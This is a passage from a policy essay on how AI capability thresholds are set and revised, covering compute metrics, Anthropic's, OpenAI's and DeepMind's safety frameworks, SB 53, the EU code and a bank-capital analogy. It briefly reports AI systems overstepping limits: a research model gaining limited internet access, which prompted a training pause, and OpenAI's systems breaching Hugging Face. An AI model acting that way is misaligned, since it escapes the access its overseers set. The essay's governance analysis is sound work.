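Adding a new chemical to the Montreal Protocol requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. An AI treaty could similarly require ratification to replace compute with another metric, but only a vote to change the compute limit. Agreement would probably be harder to reach than it was on ozone, because industry had substitutes for the banned chemicals, while governments may see the most capable AI models as essential to their security.

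### Measuring capability and choosing a threshold

There is a strong case for letting specialists decide how to measure something. A standing technical committee would probably have quickly noticed that the California staff had mistaken FLOP for a measure of speed, and it might have replaced MTOPS years before the US government did.

Choosing a threshold also means deciding how much risk to accept and who should pay to reduce it. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement can let the capabilities available below its limits rise over time, because the organisations with the most compute will use their better models to defend against weaker ones. The draft treaty's much lower limits make sense only if that defence might fail. More accurate FLOP counts wouldn't settle this, and engineers have no special authority to decide how much risk the public should accept.

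JTC 21's experts seem to have recognised the limits of their role. Their draft risk management standard requires each AI provider to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", as DIN explains. A private committee may be right to show such restraint, but legislators who hoped the standard would settle the question have mostly passed it on to the companies.

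Letting specialists write the counting rule while officials set the threshold doesn't quite work as a compromise, because the counting rule can also move models across the threshold, as the earlier example of synthetic data showed.

A legislature could deal with this by requiring the specialists to recalculate the totals for all known models before they change the rule. If no model crosses the threshold, the public authority could approve the new edition within days. If some do, the authority would have to follow the same procedure as for changing the threshold itself. The authority would need confidential compute figures from developers to do this properly.

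## Letting AI companies revise their own thresholds

AI companies set thresholds that measure danger more directly than FLOP counts do, and they can change these thresholds without permission from a legislature or agency. On 8 July 2026, Anthropic revised its definition of the point at which AI is dramatically speeding up AI research. Crossing that point would normally mean the pace of progress had doubled. METR later calculated that Anthropic's unpublished figures implied an acceleration of 1.97 times as of 15 July.

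The definition is part of Anthropic's company safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. Each company writes its own thresholds, tests its models against them and pays for the safeguards. The company usually knows better than any official when a threshold is out of date, but it also has more to gain from redefining the threshold to suit itself.

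### Who approves a change

Anthropic describes its procedure most precisely. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose a change. The board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors. Anthropic must list the differences and publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice. The officer also decides how to interpret the policy, without a board vote.

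Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can accept or reject. A board committee oversees the decisions. The framework commits OpenAI to reviewing the text at least once a year but sets no notice period for changes.

These procedures depend on the people who run them. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained.

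The third version of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, also commits the company to review it every year, or sooner if the company has reason to think it is no longer adequate. The framework gives much less detail than Anthropic's policy about who has to approve a revision.

### Security rules changed eight days before they applied

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Level 3, or ASL-3, includes filters against weapons-related requests and protection against theft of the model's weights. Until May 2025 the security standard covered every insider except highly sophisticated employees working for a foreign state. On 14 May Anthropic also excluded other sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised. On 22 May it applied ASL-3 for the first time, to Claude Opus 4.

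Anthropic kept the capability threshold the same but made the required safeguards easier to provide just as a model needed them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that Anthropic had quietly weakened the requirements at the last minute so that the company could meet them.

Anthropic called the revision minor. It argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak (a way around the filters) was more likely to cause than theft. It added that few employees could steal a model. This is a fair reason to spend more on filters. But one employee who stole the weights and posted them online would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model, so the argument doesn't justify leaving insiders out altogether.

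Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before it developed models at the level below. It explained that dangerous capabilities don't fall naturally into discrete levels. But the promise had also stopped the company from writing a test after seeing how its model would score.

### OpenAI drops persuasion and makes allowance for rivals

The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, tracked four kinds of danger, including persuasion. OpenAI rated models low, medium, high or critical in each category and could release a model only if it rated medium or below with safeguards in place. It rated GPT-4o and several later models medium for persuasion, one level below the rating that would have blocked their release.

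In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a danger. It kept tracking biological and chemical weapons and cybersecurity, and added AI self-improvement. A tracked danger now had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either too fast or too lasting to remedy. OpenAI judged that persuasion didn't meet these criteria. It planned to handle persuasion through its usage rules, such as a ban on political campaigning, and by investigating misuse.

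Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the decision and a similar complaint from some Members of the European Parliament about the EU's draft code of practice, which had made testing for disinformation voluntary. Fortune also pointed out that persuasion isn't always harmful, since researchers had used chatbots to make people question conspiracy theories. That makes a threshold for persuasion hard to write, but Google DeepMind added one for harmful manipulation five months later, covering models that could change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations on a large scale.

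In the same revision, OpenAI also said it might relax its own safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements if a rival lab* (2025) quotes the conditions from OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly admit the adjustment and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the danger of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

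The clause didn't lower any threshold by itself, and the promise to announce an adjustment is valuable. However, OpenAI would judge whether it had met the conditions, and it would be comparing itself with a company whose safeguards it could see only from outside. Anthropic's 2024 policy already contained a similar exception.

The standards that remained are also hard to check. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on an online forum, objects that safeguards for models at the High level only have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and that the framework doesn't indicate how much assurance is enough. A company can relax a standard this vague without revising the text.

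### Anthropic gives up its promise to stop

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The next version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced that commitment with two lists: what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't promise to follow alone.

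Anthropic's reason was that safety depends on every leading developer. If Anthropic paused while less careful companies carried on, those companies would set the pace of AI development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It acknowledged that this situation hadn't arisen yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Version 3 also requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months, and to publish safety goals and grade itself against them. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to dangers others have already created, both the board and the trust must approve the report. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* observes that the reports let Anthropic signal that it considers the industry's overall risk unacceptable even when it decides to go ahead.

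A model was already approaching one of the old thresholds. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had announced that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Anthropic probably didn't rewrite the thresholds to avoid crossing this one, because crossing it would have required the company to show that it had dealt with the risk of its models pursuing harmful goals, and it had already published a report on that risk for Opus 4.6.

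The loss of the promise to stop matters more. Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay development if it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The delay would last until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. In a close race, the condition about competitors is never met. Anthropic, which has more experience than most companies with setting its own thresholds, thinks the best solution is for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all frontier developers. That amounts to an argument against leaving companies in charge of their own thresholds.

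### A research threshold that kept moving

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for AI-assisted research several times.

| Version | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | Fully automating entry-level AI research; a second, higher level was a dramatic acceleration in the growth of effective compute |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
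| 3.1, April 2026 | The same doubling, but explicitly of overall progress in AI capabilities, not of researchers' productivity |
| 3.4, July 2026 | As before, but AI help that only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere doesn't count |

Under the current text, a model also crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

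In Anthropic's example of doubling, training compute triples in an ordinary year and better algorithms give another threefold gain, for a ninefold gain in total. Two years of such progress in one year would give a gain of 9², or 81. An acceleration of 1.97 would give 9 to the power 1.97, or about 76. Nobody can measure AI progress accurately enough to tell 76 from 81, so METR's figure could easily mean that Anthropic had crossed its threshold in July.

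The July revision excludes a case that the earlier wording left open. Suppose the yearly gain would have fallen from 9 to 3 without AI help, and AI brought it back to 9. AI would have doubled the rate of progress, since 3² is 9, but overall progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic argues that such a trend might simply continue at the same speed, and says it wants the threshold to identify the start of dramatic self-improvement. That is a sensible description of the danger, but AI would be doing just as much of the research in the excluded case, so Anthropic would need to watch it just as closely.

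A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had narrowed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company now considers only whether a model can replace scarce human experts. Mowshowitz finds this reasonable as the main scenario but worries about ignoring other routes to a weapon. More generally, he expects laboratories to change a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to respond to an obviously dangerous model even if it hasn't crossed one. He approves of most of their recent release decisions but wants a much higher bar for changing a rule when a model is about to trigger it.

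Once Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the research threshold, the company must obtain an external review of any risk report that covers the model and has significant redactions. Anthropic's executives, board or trust decide whether the redactions are significant.

METR reviewed the August report before any such duty applied. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Readers can't settle the question themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the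 evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

Then, on 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold after all. It cited its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, because the policy counts a doubling whether observed or expected. A company that wanted only to avoid its own threshold would probably not have done this. But Anthropic made the announcement in an amendment to its share prospectus, where leaving out important information can be illegal. Zinner found no separate notice in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, and the filing didn't identify the future models or state how much acceleration Anthropic expected.

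### OpenAI's rewrite after Astra

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development, even if the company never releases it. In August 2026 OpenAI's Astra was approaching that level for cybersecurity, and the company was also dealing with its own systems' breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting the framework and introduced monitoring that added about 20% to its compute costs.

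On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical level under the existing framework. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step, which closely matched the 2025 definition. OpenAI applied the old threshold to its most valuable new model before replacing the framework, although rewriting the framework first could have been a way to keep Astra below the Critical threshold.

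The new approach puts more checks earlier in a model's life. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should document their safety evidence before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify this. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a model needed one review before it moved from research to use by staff and another before release.

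These changes tighten OpenAI's duties, but they are harder to compare with the old duties than a new number would be with an old one. A "safety case" is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. OpenAI describes complete safety cases as an aspiration, so somebody at the company still has to decide when an incomplete one is good enough.

| Revision | Did the measure improve? | Effect on duties | Was a model near the old line? |
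|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI drops persuasion, April 2025 | No, OpenAI removed it | Looser | Several were one level below |
| OpenAI's clause on rivals, April 2025 | No change | Allows looser safeguards later | Not tied to a model |
| Anthropic narrows ASL-3 security, May 2025 | No change | Looser | Yes, Claude Opus 4 |
| Google DeepMind adds manipulation, September 2025 | Yes, it covers another danger | Tighter | None that Google disclosed |
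| Anthropic's version 3, February 2026 | More flexible but less precise | Looser on stopping, tighter on reporting | Yes, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Anthropic's research threshold, July 2026 | Clearer | Looser | Yes, on METR's figures |
| OpenAI's rewrite, from August 2026 | Yes, it adds checks during training | Mostly tighter | Yes, Astra |

Companies often revised their rules when a model was close to triggering them. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove a bad motive, because that is also when a company has to read its definition closely and discovers it is ambiguous. The published reasons are mostly sensible. An outsider would need the test results and internal discussions to tell which revisions the company would have made anyway.

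### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. They must review it at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The 30 days start when the change is made, while the waiting period for computer exports comes before a change takes effect. A developer could loosen a threshold on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and publish its justification on 31 March. Anthropic's own rule is stricter because it requires publication by the date the change takes effect. The law also sets no standard for the justification and gives nobody the power to reject it.

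SB 53 makes a developer's existing framework enforceable by letting the Attorney General seek up to $1 million for each violation. This gives companies a reason to keep their commitments, but also to write vaguer ones, because a promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk is hard to break.

Companies can also separate the document the state enforces from the one that guides their decisions. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal requirements, while the company keeps developing its Preparedness Framework for its own purposes. OpenAI says the two together describe its practices. If a company loosened only its voluntary document, it might still owe California a justification, depending on how much of that document it had incorporated into the legal one.

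A dispute in February 2026 showed that a company can also change what a threshold means without revising its text. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by leaving out safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, which OpenAI's framework seemed to require at that level. OpenAI denied this, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. A company that reinterprets a threshold this way can argue that it has made no change that needs justifying.

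The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for more. Its safety chapter is voluntary, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed it, and companies that don't sign must show the Commission another way of complying with the AI Act. Signatories must:

- keep their framework up to date and at least in line with the state of the art
- assess it every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think it or their compliance with it has been seriously undermined
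- record how and why they changed it, with a version number and date
- give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming an update

The biggest difference from California is the unredacted copy, which lets officials compare the new threshold with the confidential evidence developers supply about their models. However, the AI Office doesn't approve updates in advance, and its small staff would have had to examine five versions of Anthropic's policy in the first seven months of 2026.

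### What happened when banks measured their own risk

Regulators have more experience of this problem with banks. A bank must fund part of each loan with its shareholders' money, called capital, to absorb losses. Under the older rules, regulators fixed the amount for each broad type of loan. The Basel II agreement of 2004 let large banks estimate the probability that each borrower would default and put that estimate into an official formula for the required capital.

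A lower estimate of default risk saves a bank money. Under that formula, a bank needs about €9.20 of capital for a typical €100 business loan if it reports a 2% chance of default, and about €7.40 if it reports 1%.

Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied the change in Germany in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022). Supervisors had to approve each internal model, so banks moved their loans to the new system in stages from 2007. For some years, the same bank had some loans under its own models and others under the fixed rules. The researchers could therefore compare the two groups within each bank and separate the effect of the models from differences between banks.

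An earlier version of the study found that the banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual default rates. Loans made under the internal models defaulted more often than other loans, although the banks held less capital against them. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew about the extra risk. Large banks then expanded their lending at the expense of smaller banks that had kept the fixed rules.

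Matthew Plosser and João Santos used a different comparison in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018). In the United States, several banks often share one large loan, and each reports its own estimate of the borrower's risk. Banks with less capital, which had the most to gain from a low estimate, tended to report lower risk. The differences reached a percentage point across a portfolio, enough to raise a typical loan portfolio's capital ratio by as much as a third. These banks' estimates also explained less of the interest they charged, so the estimates seem to have contained less information.

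Regulators kept internal models but limited their use. The European Central Bank carried out 200 investigations at 65 banks and made them add about €275 billion to their risk totals, an increase of roughly 12% for the models it examined. In 2017 the international Basel Committee banned internal models for some risks and set a floor for the rest. A bank that would need €8 billion of capital under the standard rules will eventually have to hold at least €5.8 billion, even if its own models produce a lower figure. The EU is phasing in this floor from 2025 to 2030.

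AI companies face a similar temptation to underestimate their models' capabilities. A developer whose model scores just below a threshold can save months of work and release it sooner, and the developer decides how hard to push the model in testing. In its 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as letting it try several times. It thought the risk of seriously underestimating the model was low. A bank supervisor would expect similar errors in a bank's own measurements to favour the bank.

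AI regulation differs from bank regulation in several ways, mostly to its disadvantage. Banks see thousands of defaults, so researchers can eventually check the banks' estimates, but nobody can wait for a series of AI catastrophes to find out whether a threshold was too high. Several banks assess the same borrower, whereas usually only the developer can test an unreleased model thoroughly. Banks in the EU need a supervisor's approval for material changes to their models, while an AI company can rewrite both the test and the threshold.

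Other differences favour the AI companies. Their frameworks began as voluntary promises, and a company that only wanted to avoid duties could have written much weaker ones. Banks gained from each low estimate, whereas an AI company can gain customers' or officials' trust by admitting that its model is dangerous. OpenAI, in its decision on Astra, and Anthropic, in its November decision, both reported high results about themselves, which would be unexpected based on the bank studies.

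### How quickly companies can act

Companies see a new ability first, often months before release, and have the staff and computing power to test it properly. They can also respond before they are certain. When Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it hadn't established that the model had crossed the threshold but could no longer rule it out. An agency that wanted to impose the same safeguards would have needed evidence that could survive a lawsuit.

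OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and resumed on 1 October. The public comment period on a single proposed rule in the United States usually lasts longer than this pause did. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out further voluntary steps, including a delay of at least six weeks to the first stage of training for Anthropic's next model.

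Self-revision also lets a company correct a badly written threshold while it still matters. After readers noticed that "doubling the rate of progress" in version 3.0 could refer to researchers' productivity, Anthropic published a clearer definition within 37 days. California's Legislature would normally take more than a year to fix the same sentence. If Anthropic could not have changed the wording itself, it might have spent that time preparing for the wrong event.

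But the companies made their fastest and most cautious decisions without rewriting a threshold. Anthropic applied its existing ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4, and OpenAI applied its existing Critical level to Astra. The pause in September and the training delay in November didn't require either company to change its thresholds. Developers need to be free to add safeguards immediately, and a law could allow this while making them wait before they loosen a threshold.

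## One change followed through every arrangement, and the safeguards against misuse

Suppose a law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, as California's does, and somebody wants to lower the threshold to 10²⁵ and add a capability test that would cover any smaller model that could give a novice substantial help in building a biological weapon. The lower threshold would probably cover many of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. DeepSeek's V4-Pro would still fall about 3% below the threshold on pre-training compute, but the capability test might cover it.

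The effect of the capability test depends heavily on whether the law joins the two conditions with "or" or "and". *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares two versions of California's SB 1047. The May 2024 version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or with enough compute to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much. The final version dropped the performance test and covered only models that exceeded the compute threshold and cost more than $100 million to train. Better methods would have brought more models under the earlier version, while cheaper computing would have taken models out of the final one. If a legislator changed "or" to "and" in the proposal here, the capability test would exempt models instead of adding them.

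### Six ways to make the change

The table assumes that each body has the power to make both parts of the change. The times run from the formal start of the procedure to the day the new rule takes effect, and they are rough estimates based on the precedents.

| Arrangement | Shortest and likely time | Who can start it | Who can stop it | Reasons it must publish | Who gains from the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
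| Legislature alone (California) | 3 months; 12 months | Any legislator | A committee, either house or the governor | None | Developers just below 10²⁶, who only have to block the bill once |
| Executive after notice (US computer exports) | 2 months; 7 months | The President | Congress, by passing a law | A report answering set questions | The government and any company it favours |
| Regulator with a legislative veto (EU) | 2 months; 6 to 9 months | The European Commission | Parliament or the Council | The reasons for the act | Those the Commission listens to while drafting |
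| Agency rulemaking (US) | Days in an emergency; 14 months | The agency | The White House, a court or Congress | Its evidence and replies to significant comments | Developers with good lawyers |
| Standards body (EU) | 1 year; 3 years or more | The Commission, by requesting a standard | The standards bodies, or the Commission when it reviews the result | Few that the public can see | Companies with experts on the committee |
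| Company | The same day; about a month | Its managers | Its board | In California, a justification within 30 days | The company |

Legislatures can act quickly when they face a deadline. The EU's original AI Act took more than three years from the Commission's proposal in 2021 to publication in July 2024, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). But the Commission proposed the law that amended it in November 2025, the European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on 16 June, and the amendments became law on 8 July. Legislators hurried because duties were about to begin in August. A threshold that is slowly going out of date creates no such deadline.

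Standards bodies are the slowest of the six and explain little to the public, so they are a poor choice for setting the threshold, even if they write good measurement methods.

The power to start a change matters as much as the power to stop one. Only the Commission can propose a delegated act, and it didn't do so when France asked. In the United States, anyone can petition an agency to begin a rulemaking, and the agency must give reasons if it refuses. So a researcher who found a dangerous model below the threshold could at least make the agency explain why it was not changing the threshold.

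Few of these bodies could make the whole change under existing or proposed laws. The European Commission could, and a company could immediately adopt both parts for its own models, though its competitors wouldn't have to follow.

The capability test would also take longer to prepare than the new number, because somebody has to write the tasks, try them on several models and decide what counts as substantial help. If legislators insist on making both changes at once, the lower threshold can't take effect until the test is ready.

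### Raising the threshold again

Now suppose the law has a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and a capability test, and the government wants to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ and drop the test. The EU AI Act's *Chapter XI* would give Parliament and the Council the same three months to object as they had to the original change. California's Legislature would need as many votes as it did for the original change. The computer export law set the same waiting period for raising its threshold as for lowering it.

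American law makes it slightly easier for an agency to remove duties than to add them. A rule normally can't take effect until at least 30 days after the agency publishes it, but the Administrative Procedure Act waives that wait for a rule that relieves a restriction. Companies don't need time to prepare for having fewer duties, but the wait also gives opponents a chance to ask a court to suspend the rule before a developer releases a model under it.

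Emergency rulemaking, unlike ordinary rulemaking, favours stricter rules, because an agency would rarely have an urgent safety reason to raise a threshold. The FRONTIER Act would favour looser rules much more strongly than ordinary rulemaking does, since its Under Secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it.

US arms export law has the opposite bias. The President must notify two congressional committees at least 30 days before removing an item from the Munitions List, which has the strictest export controls, according to notes on the law reproduced by CustomsMobile. The notice must describe any controls that will replace the old ones. Adding an item requires no such wait.

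### What delay and haste cost

A simple calculation helps to compare a slow arrangement with a quick one:

Cost of waiting = monthly harm from the stale metric × extra months of delay

Expected cost of quick change = chance of a self-serving revision × monthly harm it does × months until somebody reverses it

Suppose the quick arrangement saves ten months. The harm figures below are in arbitrary units, and all the numbers are invented to show how the calculation works.

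| | Dangerous small models are spreading | A powerful company wants a favour |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly harm from the stale metric | 10 | 3 |
| Extra months of delay | 10 | 10 |
| **Cost of waiting** | **100** | **30** |
| Chance of a self-serving revision | 10% | 40% |
| Monthly harm from that revision | 15 | 15 |
| Months until somebody reverses it | 20 | 20 |
| **Expected cost of quick change** | **30** | **120** |

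The quick arrangement is better in the left-hand column, and the slow one is better in the right-hand column. A self-serving revision would do 300 units of harm in both. The quick arrangement becomes the worse choice if more than a third of revisions are self-serving with the left-hand harm figures, or more than a tenth with the right-hand figures.

Reversing a bad revision sooner can help as much as preventing one. If somebody could undo it after five months instead of twenty, the expected harm in the right-hand column would fall from 120 to 30, the same as the harm from waiting. Cutting the chance of a self-serving revision from 40% to 10% would have the same effect.

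Nobody has good estimates of these quantities. Presidents raised the computer export threshold five times, and one of the increases looked convenient, but five cases are far too few to establish how often changes are self-serving. The calculation also leaves out honest mistakes and assumes the slow arrangement produces no self-serving changes, which is too favorable to legislatures.

Its most serious weakness is that it assumes harm stops when somebody reverses the revision. If a government raises the threshold and a developer then publishes the weights of a dangerous model, lowering the threshold again won't recover the weights. A threshold that is too low does less lasting damage. Developers write unnecessary reports, and perhaps delay some useful models, until officials correct it. This difference is the best reason to be more careful about loosening a rule than about tightening it.

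### Judging a change by the law's purpose

A legislature can state the metric's purpose, so that officials and judges can check each change against it. The Institute for Law & AI gives sample wording under which updates could cover only the most advanced models in at least one domain, or models that "materially and substantially increase the risk" of a named harm.

The lower threshold might fail this test. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024. The new rule would cover it, although much better models have long since overtaken it and it probably adds little danger. The proposal would fit the purpose better if it covered only models trained after the change. Erben and colleagues mention such cut-off dates but worry about complicating the rules. They would lower a threshold only as a last resort and use other powers to deal with capabilities that come to need less compute.

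A law's stated purpose can be too broad to constrain anyone. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces that law's findings, in which legislators aim to warn the public about serious risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". An official could cite the risks to justify a lower threshold, or the burden to justify a higher one. The legislators did make clear that they expected they might need to pass another law if models from smaller companies or behind the frontier became dangerous. They could have made the purpose more useful by saying which aim should prevail when the two conflict.

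### Showing which models would move

Another safeguard is to report the old and new metrics side by side, perhaps for six months before the change takes effect. The regulator would publish a list of the models covered by each. If the only difference was one company's model, everybody would see it in time to object. This would take almost no extra work for a new compute threshold, because developers would compare the same total with two numbers, but a new test or counting rule would take more.

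Companies can manipulate the comparison. When the EU introduced a new emissions test for cars, it planned to use the results as the baseline for future cuts. In 2018 the European Commission found that the carbon dioxide figures manufacturers declared under the new test were on average 4.5% higher than independent measurements. A higher baseline would have made the later targets easier to meet. An AI developer might instead understate its results by putting little effort into a trial of a capability test, to make its models look harmless and the test useless.

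Somebody other than the developer should therefore do the measuring. Ansari finds that the European and American compute rules all relied on developers' own figures and that no government had set up an independent technical check. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers report their compute using both of the usual methods, so that officials can look for discrepancies. They also propose protecting whistleblowers and investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. Anthropic's efficient models would presumably have triggered such an investigation in 2026, so officials should respond to an unusual result by asking questions rather than imposing a fine.

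Independent measurers still depend on developers for access, and the few people with the right skills often move between laboratories, evaluators and government. A government evaluator may also benefit from a result, for example if it makes a foreign competitor look dangerous. Funding the tests through a levy on all large developers would remove one conflict of interest, and publishing the methods would help outsiders notice the others. Capacity is also a problem. At the July staffing level reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the EU's evaluation unit would have more than two models per staff member if 80 models came under the heavier duties.

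A legislature could also forbid changes while a model is under evaluation. Such a rule would have stopped Anthropic from narrowing its ASL-3 security standard eight days before applying it to Claude Opus 4. But large developers nearly always have a model under evaluation, so a general freeze would block almost every change, including urgent ones.

Freezing the rule for each model separately would be better. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers first notify the regulator three to four weeks before training begins. The rule in force on the day of notification could apply to the model until its evaluation ends, unless an emergency required stricter safeguards. Some developers would register vague projects early to keep a lenient rule, so the freeze should lapse if training doesn't start within, say, two months.

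### Limiting how long a bad change lasts

Emergency changes should expire, because they take effect before outsiders have examined the reasons. If an emergency threshold lapses after nine months, the agency has to collect comments and justify the number within that time to keep it.

Temporary measures often last longer than planned. In February 2018 the US Drug Enforcement Administration put all substances related to fentanyl under its strictest controls for two years. Congress extended the measure several times and made it permanent in July 2025, but legislators voted each time and so took responsibility for it. An agency that could renew its own emergency rule wouldn't need anyone's agreement, so a legislature should either forbid renewal or require legislators to vote on it.

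A government that wants looser rules could also use expiry to let a justified emergency threshold lapse without giving reasons or making a decision that anybody could challenge. The agency should have to publish its evidence whether it keeps a threshold or lets it lapse.

A minimum interval between changes, such as six months, gives developers some stability, but it also keeps bad changes in place longer. If an official raised the threshold to help one company, a replacement appointed the next week would have to wait out the six months to undo it. The interval should therefore apply to new changes but not to reversals.

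Publishing the expected range for the next threshold helps developers plan training runs, but it also lets them plan to stay just below the range. If the regulator expects a threshold between 1 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer can plan a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴. That may be harmless if the smaller model is also less capable, and the capability test is meant to cover smaller models that are just as capable.

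### Making rules slower to loosen

The arms export law shows how a government can satisfy a rule against hasty loosening and still avoid later checks. In November 2019, the State Department notified the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that it intended to move certain items, including many firearms, from the Munitions List to a list run by the Commerce Department, according to a letter printed in the Congressional Record (2019). The government had to tell Congress about large sales of weapons on the old list but not on the new one, according to the Arms Control Association's *Move Signaled for Firearm Exports Changes*. Congress was therefore notified of the move but stopped receiving notices of large sales of the moved weapons once it took effect in March 2020.

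A regulator could weaken an AI rule in a similar way by leaving the threshold at 10²⁵ and excluding more compute from the count. The slower procedure should therefore apply to any decision that exempts known models from the law, whether officials call it a new threshold, a counting rule or an interpretation.

Even without such evasion, duties accumulate if tightening is easy and loosening is hard, and large companies can bear them more easily than small ones. This is a serious objection to the whole idea. For example, tightening might take three months and loosening twelve. If officials make equally many mistakes in each direction, and start correcting each as soon as they notice it, a threshold that is too low lasts four times as long as one that is too high.

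Growth in training compute makes this worse. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says the compute threshold is meant to rise over time so that it affects only a few frontier systems. A threshold that stays at 10²⁵ covers more models each year, even if nobody decides to tighten the rule. A large company with a compliance department might then lobby against raising it, because an increase would mostly help smaller competitors. The Center for Data Innovation adds that covering too many models makes an exceptional set of rules less targeted.

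The heavier the duties, the stronger the objection and the weaker the case for making them hard to remove. A small developer could cope with California's light reporting duties for a few extra months, but if the law required a licence or an expensive audit for every model, the same delay could keep it out of the market.

Legislators can also relieve small firms without raising the threshold for everyone. The Institute for Law & AI suggests lighter duties for some developers, exemptions for others, and a way to remove individual models from the rules. A model might qualify for removal if months of use showed that it hadn't materially contributed to a particular risk, or if people had stopped using it. Any exemption could be granted as a favour, so the regulator should publish its reasons and the evidence it relied on.

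*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts AI models and systems as frontier only if they perform no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability benchmarks. Rules using this definition would automatically stop covering older models, which would prevent a pile-up of obsolete ones. But a model that could help someone build a biological weapon last year can still do so after better models appear. Ending coverage automatically is therefore safer for duties such as early notification than for safeguards against a specific danger.

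The Institute for Law & AI would make it harder to tighten the rules for open-source models. It suggests that a law might generally exempt them and require stronger evidence before covering any. It considers today's open models clearly beneficial on balance, and many open developers have little money for compliance. Requiring stronger evidence is reasonable for small open models, but it is hard to defend for the most capable ones because a developer can't recall weights once other people have downloaded them.

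These objections still leave room for a modest difference between raising and lowering the threshold. The rules could require a regulator to wait an extra 60 days before raising it and to publish a list of the models that would no longer be covered, with their test results. The regulator wouldn't need a two-thirds vote or a new law. A lowered threshold could also lapse after two years unless the regulator renewed it with fresh evidence, so that duties didn't accumulate simply because nobody had reviewed them.

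### Splitting the power

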